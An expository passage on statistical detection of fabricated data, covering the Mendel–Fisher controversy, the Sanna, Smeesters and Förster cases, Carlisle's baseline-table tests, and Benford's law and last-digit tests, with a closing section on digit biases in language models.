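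### Mendel's peas

The oldest dispute over data of this kind concerns Gregor Mendel, the monk whose experiments with garden peas founded genetics. Mendel crossed plants that differed in a trait such as seed shape and then let the hybrids fertilise themselves. His theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one. He counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, where an exact 3:1 split would have been 5,493 and 1,831. The usual measure of fit is

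chi-square = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

which here is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or 0.26. When the theory is right, chi-square averages 1 for each degree of freedom, meaning each count that is free to vary. This experiment has one, because the total and the round seeds together determine the wrinkled ones. About 39% of honest experiments would fit at least as well, so there is nothing odd about this result.

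The statistician Ronald Fisher added up the figures for all the experiments. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, concluded that someone had falsified most of them "so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". His results, which Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce, were as follows:

| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Actual chi-square | Chance of a fit at least this close |
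|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.13% |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.3 | 5% |
| Examples of single plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 0.007% |

Most of the rows are unremarkable, but they all deviate in the same direction. Pires and Branco repeated the calculation with a million simulations and got an even smaller chance, about 2 in 100,000.

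Fisher also objected to Mendel's 2:1 ratios of hybrids to pure-breeding plants. The two kinds looked the same, so for most traits Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and called the parent a hybrid if any of them showed the recessive form. A hybrid has a (3/4)¹⁰ chance, or 5.6%, of producing ten offspring without it, so Mendel should have mistaken some hybrids for pure-breeding plants. Among 600 plants, he should have counted about 377 hybrids instead of the 400 that his theory predicts, but he counted 399. It is somewhat suspicious that his data fit the slightly wrong prediction better than the right one, but this is weak evidence alone, because Fisher estimated that chance would produce a deviation like this about once in 16 trials.

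Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, object that Mendel is unlikely to have grown exactly ten offspring from every plant, since some seeds fail to germinate. The objection helps Mendel's case only if he sometimes grew more than ten, because with fewer he would have overlooked even more hybrids.

Mendel's defenders have offered several innocent explanations, including that he might have stopped counting when the ratio looked right, which could produce a close fit. But that would have broken his own written rule that an experimenter must observe all members of each generation without exception.

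In 1911, while still a student, Fisher suggested that biased sorting might be the cause, with Mendel unconsciously placing doubtful plants on the side that suited him. In the seed-shape experiment, chance typically moves the count by about 37 seeds, or one in 200, so a few dozen misplaced seeds could erase a deviation of that size. The closest fit came in the five experiments on egg and pollen cells. Four of them involved seed shape and colour, where doubtful cases are easier to imagine than among tall and dwarf plants. However, Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022) argue in *Mendel* that traits such as seed colour do fall into distinct groups. If so, there were fewer doubtful peas to misplace, and biased sorting explains less of the close fit.

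By 1936 Fisher was considering the possibility that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected had deceived him. That would clear Mendel of dishonesty, but the data would still be false. Nobody has identified such an assistant, and the theory could account for almost any pattern in the data, so it is hard to test.

Pires and Branco propose instead that Mendel repeated experiments that had gone badly. In their model, he repeats any experiment whose fit is among the worst 20% and reports the better of the two attempts. About a third of simulations under that rule fit as closely as the real data. Mendel did repeat one disappointing experiment, which gave 60 hybrids to 40 pure plants at first and 65 to 35 the second time, and he mentioned others whose figures he left out. But he published both results of the one he repeated. The model also assumes he could have repeated each of the 84 comparisons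 separately, although 26 came from a single three-trait experiment.

Ellis and colleagues deny that there is anything to explain. Earlier analysts had left out four plants that Mendel described as extremes, including one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. With these plants included, chi-square for 88 comparisons is 86 or 91, depending on how one experiment is treated, and either total is almost exactly what would be expected by chance. But the four plants contribute about 41 of that total, and Mendel chose them because they were extreme. Including them raises the total without adding any variation to the other 84 results.

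Ellis and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that Mendel's other example plants were not a random selection either. Their better argument is that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants. If he did, some of his results were not independent, and Fisher's odds are too extreme. The fit still looks too close for a complete and unbiased record, but an honest man who sorted or selected a little in his own favour could have produced it.

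### Sanna's hot sauce and Smeesters's folders

Mendel had an exact prediction, so any small liberty with the data that improved the fit also reduced the scatter. Simonsohn (2014) points out in *Fake Data* that this does not excuse Smeesters or Lawrence Sanna, another psychologist whose results he had exposed as fabricated. Each man's results were too similar to one another, and that similarity did not support his hypotheses. A researcher who wants one group to score higher than another gains nothing by making several groups equally variable.

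Sanna and colleagues predicted that people who were physically higher up would behave more kindly. In one experiment, participants poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. On average, those on a theatre stage poured 40 grams, those in the orchestra pit poured 86 and those who stayed on the level poured 66. Yet the standard deviations, which measure how much people within each group differed, were almost the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

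Simonsohn measured this similarity by taking the standard deviation of the three standard deviations, which was 0.54. He then simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing groups of 15 at random from bell-shaped distributions that had the reported averages and a common standard deviation of 25.11. Using a common value favours Sanna, because any difference between the true standard deviations would tend to make the simulated ones less similar. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulated experiments produced standard deviations as similar as the published ones.

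A result of 1.3% is far too common to support an accusation, so Simonsohn combined the paper's three experiments. One measured grams of sauce, another minutes and the third fish in a computer game. To put them on the same scale, he divided each figure by the standard error of a standard deviation, which is roughly how far chance moves it. For the hot sauce this gives

0.54 / (25.11/√30) = 0.54/4.58 = 0.12

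The average for the three experiments was 0.17. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers scored that low.

Simonsohn had noticed the similarity between the standard deviations before he tested it, so he checked other papers for it. In an earlier paper by Sanna, they were so similar that the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 58 billion. Other researchers who had used similar measures got much more varied standard deviations. He also compared sets of two or three groups from Sanna's papers with sets from a recent issue of a psychology journal. All 17 of Sanna's sets scored 0.25 or less, compared with 4 of the 39 from the journal. Low scores were about ten times as common in Sanna's work, but 17 results from one person are a poor guide to fabricators in general.

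Finally, Simonsohn asked the authors for the raw data, which ruled out a misprint in the published table. He also repeated the simulations with the actual observations instead of bell curves, in case the measures had an unusual distribution, and the chance was still only 11 in 100,000. In one experiment the gap between the highest and lowest values was 10 in all three groups, and in another it was 76, 76 and 74. Such gaps normally vary a lot because each depends on just two participants.

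In Smeesters's study, the group averages were too similar. Participants received instructions in a coloured folder, wrote about a model or a professor, and then answered 20 general-knowledge questions. Smeesters expected six of the 12 groups to do well and six to do badly. The low averages ranged from 9.07 to 9.78 and the high ones from 11.43 to 12.07. With about 14 people in a group, chance should move each average by about 0.75 points, so the averages within each set should have differed roughly three times as much as they did. Simonsohn found so little variation in only 21 of 100,000 simulations. He found the same problem in two more of Smeesters's papers.

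Individual scores in the raw data were also spread too evenly, with no score occurring more than three times in any group. The chance of this was also 21 in 100,000. In the simulations, evenness was only weakly related to how similar the averages were, so the two oddities are nearly independent evidence, and no simulated dataset had both. In the T-shirt study that lacked round prices, people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other, almost identical one (a correlation of −0.67). When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was 0.80.

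Smeesters told the university committee that he might have miscoded two questions, and that people who got one hard question right might always have got another right. Either would have made the results vary more. Dropping inattentive participants cannot explain the similar averages either, because it reduces the spread within groups, so the averages should look further apart relative to that spread. Smeesters and Sanna both resigned after investigations. Simonsohn was almost certain of fraud in another case but couldn't get the raw data, and he did not name its author.

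*"Just Posting It" works, leads to new retraction in Psychology* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes a retracted paper in which 25 people in one experiment and 24 in another estimated the size of coins. Put in order, the two lists of estimates were identical except that one had an extra 5. The corresponding author, Wen-Bin Chiou, explained that a research assistant had sorted the column. But sorting changes only the order of the numbers, and the suspicious feature was how often each number occurred.

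### Förster's straight lines

The case of Jens Förster, a social psychologist then at the University of Amsterdam, is less settled. In his experiments, some participants did a task that directed their attention to details, others did one that directed it to the whole, and a control group did neither. All then took a test of creative or analytic thinking. In a 2012 paper with Markus Denzler, the control group's average was almost exactly halfway between the other two groups' averages in all 12 studies.

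There is nothing suspicious about a true effect that is exactly halfway, but a control group of 20 people will seldom land on the midpoint. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake-Data Colada*, measured the distance as

|(high + low)/2 − control| / (high − low)

where each word stands for a group's average. For averages of 0, 61 and 100, the control is 11% off. Förster's controls were 2.3% off on average. Judging from the size of the effects he reported, chance should have put them about 15% off. Nelson and Simonsohn ran 100,000 simulations in which the true control average was exactly halfway and never got a result as straight as his. The size of the effect also varied too little from study to study, and again no simulation matched it.

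The investigation had begun with an anonymous complaint in 2012 about three of Förster's papers, which together reported 40 experiments. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* reprints the complaint's abstract, which puts the combined odds of such straight lines at 1 in 508 quintillion. The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on that page, warned against taking this figure literally. The complainant probably chose to test straightness after seeing the straight lines, and the calculation treats scores on short scales as if they could take any value. Hennig still thought the data looked "pretty fishy", and even odds a billion times higher would be only 1 in 508 billion.

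Selective reporting, the obvious innocent explanation, would not explain the lines. A researcher who picks studies for their significant differences has no reason to prefer those with a control group in the exact middle. It would help to explain why all 12 studies succeeded, which is suspicious for a different reason. Förster wrote in an email that he had run several studies and reported only the best, according to Replication Index's *How Power Analysis Could Have Prevented the Sad Story of Dr. Förster* (2015). The blog initially left open whether such practices could account for the pattern, but *Further reflections on the linearity in Dr. Förster's Data* (2015) concluded that they could not.

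Förster has always denied manipulating data. In a letter in Retraction Watch's *Social psychologist Förster denies misconduct, calls charge terrible misjudgment* (2014), he said that the results were unlikely but possible, that other laboratories had replicated his findings, and that nobody could say who had changed the data or how. He had thrown away the paper questionnaires when he moved to a smaller office, but said the data files contained all the information from the questionnaires.

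The Dutch national board for research integrity was not persuaded. According to Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites "unavoidable" conclusion of data manipulation* (2014), the board called the conclusion of manipulation "unavoidable" and complained that Förster could not account for the raw data. Its expert had analysed men and women separately and found that the straight lines disappeared. This counts against the idea that the scoring scale produced the lines, because a scale would have affected both sexes. It adds less to the case against chance, since smaller groups scatter more anyway.

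Förster's argument that the results were possible is correct but weak, because it would apply to almost any dataset. The university commissioned three statisticians to examine more of his work, and in 2015 they reported strong evidence of "low veracity" in eight papers. They relied partly on a new measure of straightness one of them had introduced. Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, found that all 12 studies in the 2012 paper scored above 2 on this measure, compared with 3 of 21 studies by other authors. Förster's supporters had better arguments about this follow-up. Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, agreed that the original complaint held up, but considered any such test unreliable for a single experiment. Förster's co-authors Liberman and Denzler (2015), in *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief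 in low data veracity*, called the whole report biased and statistically wrong.

The journal editor Roger Giner-Sorolla examined the evidence against one paper and declined to retract it. An honest experiment could fail the new test up to 8.09% of the time, and four of the paper's 12 experiments had failed. The chance of that is about 1.24%. Giner-Sorolla thought this evidence was too weak for a journal that publishes over 100 articles a year. If every article contained 12 such experiments, about one honest article a year would look as bad. One of the four suspicious results also ran against Förster's hypothesis, and without it the paper would have missed the statisticians' threshold. For the retracted 2012 paper, the odds on the older test were 1 in 33 million. Retraction Watch's *Journal adds concern notice to paper by psychologist Jens Förster* (2017) quotes Giner-Sorolla as saying that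 the editors were "operating in the dark" with the original records lost.

By then, journals had retracted three of the eight papers and attached expressions of concern to three others, and the American Psychological Association had decided to keep the remaining two. Two of the retractions came from a settlement with the German Society for Psychology. Retraction Watch's *Psychologist Jens Forster settles case by agreeing to 2 retractions* (2015) reports that the settlement involved no admission or finding of fault.

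### Baseline tables and the Fujii trials

Randomised medical trials are well suited to this kind of test because researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so before treatment the groups should differ in age or weight only by chance. Most papers report these characteristics for each group in a baseline table. Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, and the standard deviation of age is 12 years. The difference between the groups' average ages then has a standard error of 12 × √(2/50), or 2.4 years. A difference of less than 0.1 years would occur in about 3% of honest trials, and it would be very strange for ten unrelated variables to match that closely.

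John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, turned this into a method. For each baseline variable, he calculated the probability that random assignment would produce a difference at least as large as the published one. In genuine trials, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 1 if someone has invented groups that are too alike, and near 0 if the groups differ too much. Carlisle then combined the probabilities to measure how far a trial, or an author's entire output, departed from an even spread.

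Carlisle's first large target was Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who had published many trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. Peter Kranke and two colleagues had already called Fujii's data "incredibly nice" in a 2000 letter to a journal, but the letter had little effect. Carlisle (2012), in *The analysis of 168 randomised controlled trials to test data integrity*, found that 28 of 33 variables in Fujii's trials had distributions that chance was unlikely to produce. For the worst of them, the odds were below 1 in 10³³. An inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, which also looked for patients and records, concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 of 212 papers and that 126 of the studies were entirely invented.

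The method is less reliable for a single trial by an unknown author. One reason is rounding. If the trial with 50 patients per group reports average ages to the nearest year, the two averages will be identical about 16% of the time, and a program that treats the rounded figures as exact will count each of those matches as perfect. Some variables are also correlated. Patients' weight and body mass index rise and fall together, so groups that happen to match on one will probably match on the other, and the combined calculation counts the same coincidence twice. Skewed measurements, such as days in hospital, can distort the calculation in small groups because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Some researchers also deliberately balance their groups for age or sex, which makes the groups more alike than simple chance would.

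Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found that rounding affected the distribution of baseline P-values in randomized trials, but randomization method, non-normality and correlation did not. This is reassuring about the probabilities for separate variables. Correlation is still a problem when an analyst combines those probabilities into one verdict on a trial, because the usual ways of combining them assume independence.

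Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals, in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling in 5087 randomised, controlled trials in anaesthetic and general medical journals* (2017). At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, he flagged 11% of the 72 retracted trials and 1.6% of the others. Using retraction as a rough proxy for fabrication, the likelihood ratio is about 7, so a flag would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to about 12%. Seven of the eight retracted trials he flagged were Fujii's, so the test might do much worse with other fabricators.

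One trial on his list was a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. After he flagged its baseline table, its authors discovered errors in how participants were assigned to diets, rather than fabrication. Staff had put members of the same household on the same diet, and one investigator had assigned whole clinics instead of individuals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version.

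False data are much easier to detect in a spreadsheet of individual patients than in a table of averages, which hides duplicated blocks of patients, for example. As an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with such a spreadsheet contained false data, compared with 2% of those without one. The journal did not ask everyone for a spreadsheet, and Carlisle made the judgements himself, so 44% is not an estimate for trials in general.

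Medical reviewers now tend to use baseline tables as one check among many. In 2025, Jack Wilkinson and colleagues released INSPECT-SR, a tool for systematic reviews of trials. Its checks include implausible baseline data, retraction notices, trial registration and ethical approval. The reviewer weighs all the answers to judge whether a trial is trustworthy, rather than relying on a single probability.

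## First digits, last digits and Benford's law

Carlisle's method works because random assignment determines how much two groups of patients should differ. Most numbers come without such a prediction. An auditor checking a list of invoices cannot say how widely the amounts should vary, but may still know how often they should begin with a 1. In many kinds of data, first digits follow Benford's law, and all ten digits are often equally common in the last place. Someone who invents numbers may get either pattern wrong.

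### Why so many numbers begin with 1

Under Benford's law, the probability that a number has d as its first digit is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The first digit is the leftmost one that isn't zero, so it is 4 in both 4,100 and 0.0041. Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of values, 2 in 17.6%, 3 in 12.5% and so on down to 9 in 4.6%. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 in books of logarithms, where the pages for low digits wore out first. The physicist Frank Benford made it famous in 1938 with 20,229 values, which according to Crone and Green included river lengths, populations and death rates.

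*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) illustrates the law with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. Its value begins with 1 for the twelve months it takes to reach $200. It then needs about seven months to reach $300, five more to reach $400, and less than two to get from $900 to $1,000, where the cycle starts again. The whole cycle lasts 39.9 months, so the first digit is 1 for 12/39.9, or 30.1%, of the time. In general, the value begins with the digit d for a fraction log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀(d) of the cycle, which is the formula above.

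*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* explains that anything that grows by a fixed percentage takes longer to get past the smaller leading digits, whatever the rate. The mathematician Theodore Hill proved that Benford's is the only distribution of digits that stays the same when the units change, so if the areas of lakes follow it in acres, they should also follow it in square metres.

Each invoice amount is a price multiplied by a quantity, and multiplying several varying factors tends to spread the results over several powers of ten. If the spread is wide and smooth on a logarithmic scale, each first digit gets roughly the same share as in the investment example. Hill also proved that, under certain conditions, numbers drawn from many randomly chosen distributions approach Benford's law when pooled.

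### Honest data that do not fit

Nearly all adults are between one and two metres tall, so their heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1. In feet, most begin with 5 or 6. Blood pressures and cholesterol levels also fall within a narrow range. Prices in shops and drug doses in experiments often don't follow Benford's law because people choose them. A cap on measurements can also distort the digits. Biologists who time how long a fish takes to leave its shelter usually stop at some maximum and record that time for every fish still inside.

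Averages on a rating scale from 1 to 5 can never begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9, so they cannot follow Benford's law. Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood argue in *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* that standard deviations, correlations and regression results from the same ratings will still follow it, because their first digit can be anything from 1 to 9. But a first digit can take all nine values without taking each one as often as the law predicts. In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, Diekmann (2007) found that among statistics published in a sociology journal, ordinary regression coefficients came close to the law, while standard deviations and correlations fitted much worse.

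An analyst therefore needs a reason to expect the law before testing for it, and preferably some genuine data of the same kind for comparison. Crone and Green note that the test needs continuous measurements covering a wide range and at least 250 observations, which psychologists rarely have. In a trial on psychology data, digit analysis did no better than guessing.

Later digits are less sensitive to a narrow range. The FTSE 100 share index stayed below 8,000 for decades, which distorted its first digits, but its later digits followed the law's general form reasonably well. For the second digit, that form is

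P(second digit is d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k from 1 to 9

where k is the first digit. The second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%. By the fourth digit, every value from 0 to 9 has a probability within 0.02 percentage points of 10%.

### A test on 200 invoices

Suppose the hospital manager who reported the 50% saving hands over 200 invoices, ranging from a few dollars to tens of thousands. An auditor counts the first digits and compares their frequencies with those Benford's law predicts, using the chi-square test Fisher used on Mendel's pea data.

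| First digit | Expected | Counted | (Counted − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 44 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 31 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 26 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 23 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 20 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 11.6 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 13 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 11 | 0.37 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 9.77 |

Eight of the nine counts are free to vary, so invoices that follow the law would score 8 on average. About 28% of such sets would score 9.77 or more. The usual threshold for suspicion is 15.5, which 5% of such sets would exceed. The invoices look normal by this test.

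However, the deviations form a pattern, with too few 1s and 2s and too many of every other digit. A test on the average digit detects this better. Under Benford's law, first digits average 3.44 with a standard deviation of 2.46, so the average of 200 digits has a standard error of 2.46/√200, or 0.174. The invoices average 3.93, which is 2.8 standard errors too high. A gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one set in 200.

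The second test is more sensitive here because it measures only one kind of deviation. It could easily miss a fabricator who wrote too many 3s and 4s, because those would barely change the average. The auditor should choose between the tests before counting, or the once-in-200 figure will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Very large datasets cause the opposite problem. No real data follow the law exactly, and with more than about 3,000 numbers a test can detect deviations too small to matter. Diekmann ran into this problem with only 1,457 coefficients from one journal. Their first digits failed the chi-square test (chance would produce such a result 0.7% of the time), mainly because 10.1% of them began with 5 instead of the expected 7.9%. An investigator who relied on the test alone would have flagged the whole journal, but Diekmann considered the fit close, and no digit was off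 by more than 2.2 percentage points.

### Last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise. If a scale shows 71.38 kg, a sip of water could change the 8. Over many patients, each final digit should therefore appear about 10% of the time. The analyst can test this with chi-square too, using ten equal expected counts. The data don't need to span several powers of ten, as they do for the first-digit test, but they must be precise enough for the last digit to be unpredictable and must be recorded without rounding.

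Honest people often round numbers, as Welsh and colleagues found, so uneven last digits count against a claim only if its author says a precise instrument produced the numbers. The Embassy of Good Science therefore goes too far in stating that numbers are falsified if their last digits are not uniform.

The test can detect fabrication only if people have trouble inventing random digits. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked people to make up three-digit lottery numbers. The participants knew that the digits were supposed to be random, but many still failed to produce a uniform distribution. Of the 8,280 digits they wrote, 1 was the most common, followed by 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5.

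The participants did best with the leftmost digit, but someone who succeeded in one position did not necessarily succeed in another. They also didn't share strong preferences for particular digits, so an investigator can look for unevenness but shouldn't expect every fabricator to overuse 1 or avoid 5. Mosimann and colleagues point out that an ordinary fabricator has a harder job than their participants. Someone faking a weight has to choose left-hand digits that make it plausible, and may forget that the right-hand digits should be random.

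### Invented regression coefficients

Diekmann tested this idea on numbers that had to be plausible. In three experiments at the University of Berne, students in statistics courses invented four-digit regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes when another goes up by one unit. The coefficients had to support the hypothesis that higher unemployment benefits lead to longer unemployment. The students also had to supply coefficients for nine other variables, such as education and job experience. The working paper *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (Diekmann, 2004) gives the results in detail.

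In the first two experiments, 23 students produced 230 coefficients. The first digits declined in frequency from 1 to 9 much as the law predicts, and neither set failed the chi-square test, although the second came close. Both sets failed on the second digit. In the third experiment, 14 students each invented up to 100 coefficients, so Diekmann could test them one by one:

| Digit tested | Students whose numbers failed, out of 14 |
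|---|---|
| First | 3 |
| Second | 10 |
| Third | 12 |
| Fourth | 13 |

If the students' digits had followed the law, fewer than one in 14 would have failed each test on average. Some individual results are rough because three students completed fewer than 30 coefficients, leaving only two or three expected cases for each digit. But the trend from the first digit to the fourth is hard to dismiss. The students had a sense of how large coefficients should be but filled in the remaining digits badly.

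This undermines the usual argument for first-digit tests, which is that fabricators spread first digits too evenly. It supports tests on later digits, but those are harder to run on published papers. Journals often print coefficients with only two or three digits, so there may be no fourth digit to test. Diekmann also pooled published coefficients from many articles, so the results don't show how often the table in a single honest article would fail.

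Horton and colleagues report that Diekmann and Jann (2010) doubted whether Benford's law could separate fabricated research from honest research, and argued that validating the test would require showing that honest results follow the law and fabricated ones do not. Bauer and Gross (2011) added that even if honest coefficients follow the law, the test can only catch a fabricator who has invented a large share of the numbers.

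### Papers by known fabricators

*Application of Benford's law* (Hüllemann et al., 2017) tested the first two digits of the numbers in 12 papers known to be fraudulent, all by the same Japanese author, and in 13 papers by other Japanese authors in the same field and period. All 12 fraudulent papers violated Benford's law, but so did 7 of the 13 others.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 100/54, or about 1.9, and a failed test would raise a 2% probability of fraud to less than 4%. Hüllemann and colleagues report that 63% of the flagged papers were fraudulent, but nearly half of the papers in their sample were fraudulent. They suggest that the comparison papers may not all have been honest. If that fully explained why comparison papers failed the test, over half of them would contain false data. It seems more likely that many honest medical papers report numbers that don't follow Benford's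 law.

Passing the test might be more informative than failing it, since all 12 fraudulent papers failed. But with so few papers, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and another fabricator might have different habits.

Horton and colleagues studied a larger set of papers by the accounting professor James Hunton. In 2012, a journal retracted one of his articles after a reader questioned its sample of 150 American offices. His university concluded that he had falsified data in two papers and that the rest of his work there was suspect. Journals eventually retracted 37 of his papers, many because his co-authors could not produce the data or confirm that the studies had taken place. Hunton often maintained through his lawyer that the data were genuine.

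Horton and colleagues matched Hunton's retracted papers to others from the same journal and year that used the same kind of method. They scored each paper on a version of the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between a digit's actual share and its share under Benford's law. The retracted papers averaged 0.0221 and the comparison papers 0.0148. Scores exceeded 0.02, a cut-off from earlier work, in 51% of the retracted papers and 19% of the comparison papers. A score above the cut-off therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to roughly 5%.

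A fixed cut-off for mean absolute deviation is more likely to flag short papers wrongly, because chance deviations are larger when there are fewer digits. By chance alone, 200 digits that follow the law have a mean absolute deviation of about 0.017, and the invoices in the worked example have one of 0.023 even though they pass the chi-square test. Paper length doesn't explain Hunton's higher scores, because his retracted papers contained about as many digits as the comparison papers, and the difference remained after Horton and colleagues adjusted for length, method, journal and year.

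They also built a model to predict each paper's score, and 27 of Hunton's 37 retracted papers (73%) scored above the prediction. About half of all honest papers should also score above a prediction of the average, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The comparisons involving Hunton's co-authors are more persuasive. Papers they wrote without him showed no unusual deviation. Two other articles each contained a section that relied on Hunton's data, and the authors retracted only those sections. When Horton and colleagues removed them, the articles' scores fell by about 33% and 25%, both to below 0.02. These drops are hard to attribute to the journal, the topic or the authors' style, though they come from only two articles.

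Horton and colleagues found weaker results when they tested 45 retracted papers by Stapel and three other researchers. These papers scored only 0.002 higher than their comparison papers, a borderline difference, and the regression results in the two groups did not differ at all. In a simulation, they had to replace 47% of the first digits in honest papers with random ones to reach Hunton's average score. A paper with a few invented results would probably pass the test, as Bauer and Gross had warned.

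A small comparison in biology gives some support to the average-digit test. Royal Society journals retracted two papers on animal personality (stable differences such as boldness) over irregular data. The times recorded in both papers fail the test on the first and second digits, while data from three similar papers with no known problems pass. The ordinary chi-square test also flags the two retracted papers but wrongly flags one of the other three on first digits.

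Five datasets are too few to estimate error rates, but they illustrate the danger of assuming how fabricated data will deviate. A one-sided average-digit test that looks only for first digits that are too high flags neither retracted paper, because their average first digit was too low. The files contained unexplained duplicates, and copying data can push the average in either direction.

### Bills for COVID-19 tests

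In a German city of about a million people, health officials tried both kinds of digit test on bills from 907 COVID-19 testing centres. The government paid for each test, so a centre could earn money by inventing some. Bosnjak, Dahm and colleagues (2024), in *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection*, checked the results against the 93 centres that the authorities already suspected because of complaints, police inquiries or odd test numbers.

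The first-digit test flagged 10 of the 93 suspected centres and 57 of the 814 others. The last-digit test flagged 8 of the suspected centres and 44 of the others. If the existing suspicions were correct, both likelihood ratios would be only about 1.5, and chance could explain a difference that small. First digits were also a doubtful choice for these data, because an honest centre that performs between 40 and 90 tests on a normal day will hardly ever report a number beginning with 1.

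The authorities may have suspected the wrong centres, so Bosnjak and colleagues also checked how often official investigations of the flagged centres corroborated the suspicion. They did so in 34.6% of the last-digit cases, the highest rate for any single method, and in 41.0% of cases where a centre had failed at least two of the study's four tests (the other two looked for high test volumes and few positive results).

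These rates make the tests useful for deciding where to send inspectors. How much the digits contributed is unknown, because nobody investigated a random sample of unflagged centres for comparison. Last digits can also be uneven for innocent reasons. For example, a centre that offers the same number of appointments every day may repeatedly bill for the same number of tests.

### Vote counts

Benford's law has a poor record in elections. Deckert and colleagues give the example of a close two-candidate race in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters. Each candidate gets about half the vote, so the counts will most often begin with 4, 5 or 6. For reasons like this, the political scientist Walter Mebane abandoned first digits and tested second digits instead.

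Deckert and colleagues object that nobody has explained why the second digits of honest vote counts should follow Benford's law, or why fraud should disturb the pattern. Local officials who each cheat in their own way add another source of random variation, which could even bring the counts closer to the law. They tested the law on simulated elections and on real ones in Ukraine and Russia where they had independent reasons to think fraud was common or rare, and found that it was right about as often as a coin toss.

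Mebane, in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, replied that the simulations resembled no actual election and that Deckert and colleagues had added up the votes at the wrong level. He considered the usefulness of second-digit tests an open question, and thought they would have to allow for strategic voting and other normal features of elections. That makes the method much less appealing, because its attraction was that an analyst needed only the vote counts.

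Tests of last digits are better justified here because they rest on a theory of how officials cheat. As Deckert and colleagues describe it, Beber and Scacco reasoned that officials who don't fear punishment will save effort by writing too many 0s and 5s. Officials who try to make their numbers look random will avoid repeated pairs such as 11 and 22, which should make up a tenth of two-digit endings. The whole percentages that Kobak and colleagues found in Russian results are convincing for a similar reason.

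### Digits from language models

Numbers can follow Benford's law even if nobody measured them. Slepkov, Ironside and DiBattista (2015), in *Benford's Law*, found that the answers to exercises in physics and chemistry textbooks conform to it. The exercises usually describe imaginary situations, but their answers are calculated from many different quantities. A fabricator who invents the inputs and calculates the rest may therefore produce convincing first digits without trying, and one who knows the law can aim for them.

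Language models might do the same for another reason: they learn from text full of real numbers. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) examined a large public collection of training text and found that its digits closely followed the law. It then tested six open models on seven types of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers.

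The models wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, instead of 10%. The bias was much stronger where the model went wrong. Shao and colleagues found that the frequencies of the first incorrect digits in wrong answers closely followed Benford's law. In another example, a Llama model had to double the last number in a list. When the list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, it wrongly picked 1.81, but when the list ended in 8.51 and 1.05, it correctly picked 1.05.

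Shao and colleagues traced the preference to a small group of units in the later layers of the models. Switching off the 0.01% of units that most favoured the digit 1 made 1s less common and corrected between 0.2% and 5% of the answers, depending on the model and task. But some correct answers became wrong, and overall accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that these units affect how often a model writes 1, but it is weaker evidence that they cause its mistakes, since almost any disturbance would correct a few answers by chance.

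These results suggest that numbers invented by a model could pass a Benford test, much as those invented by most of Diekmann's students did. A model that makes up a table of company sales has no real figures to draw on, so it has to rely on patterns from its training, which include a realistic preference for low digits.

Shao and colleagues did not test this, however. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and they were doing arithmetic, not inventing data. The first wrong digit can also be anywhere in a number. If a model writes 5,241 instead of 5,240, the wrong digit is the final 1, while a Benford test would use the 5. The study therefore gives little direct evidence about the leading digits of fabricated figures, and none about whether their later digits would look random.

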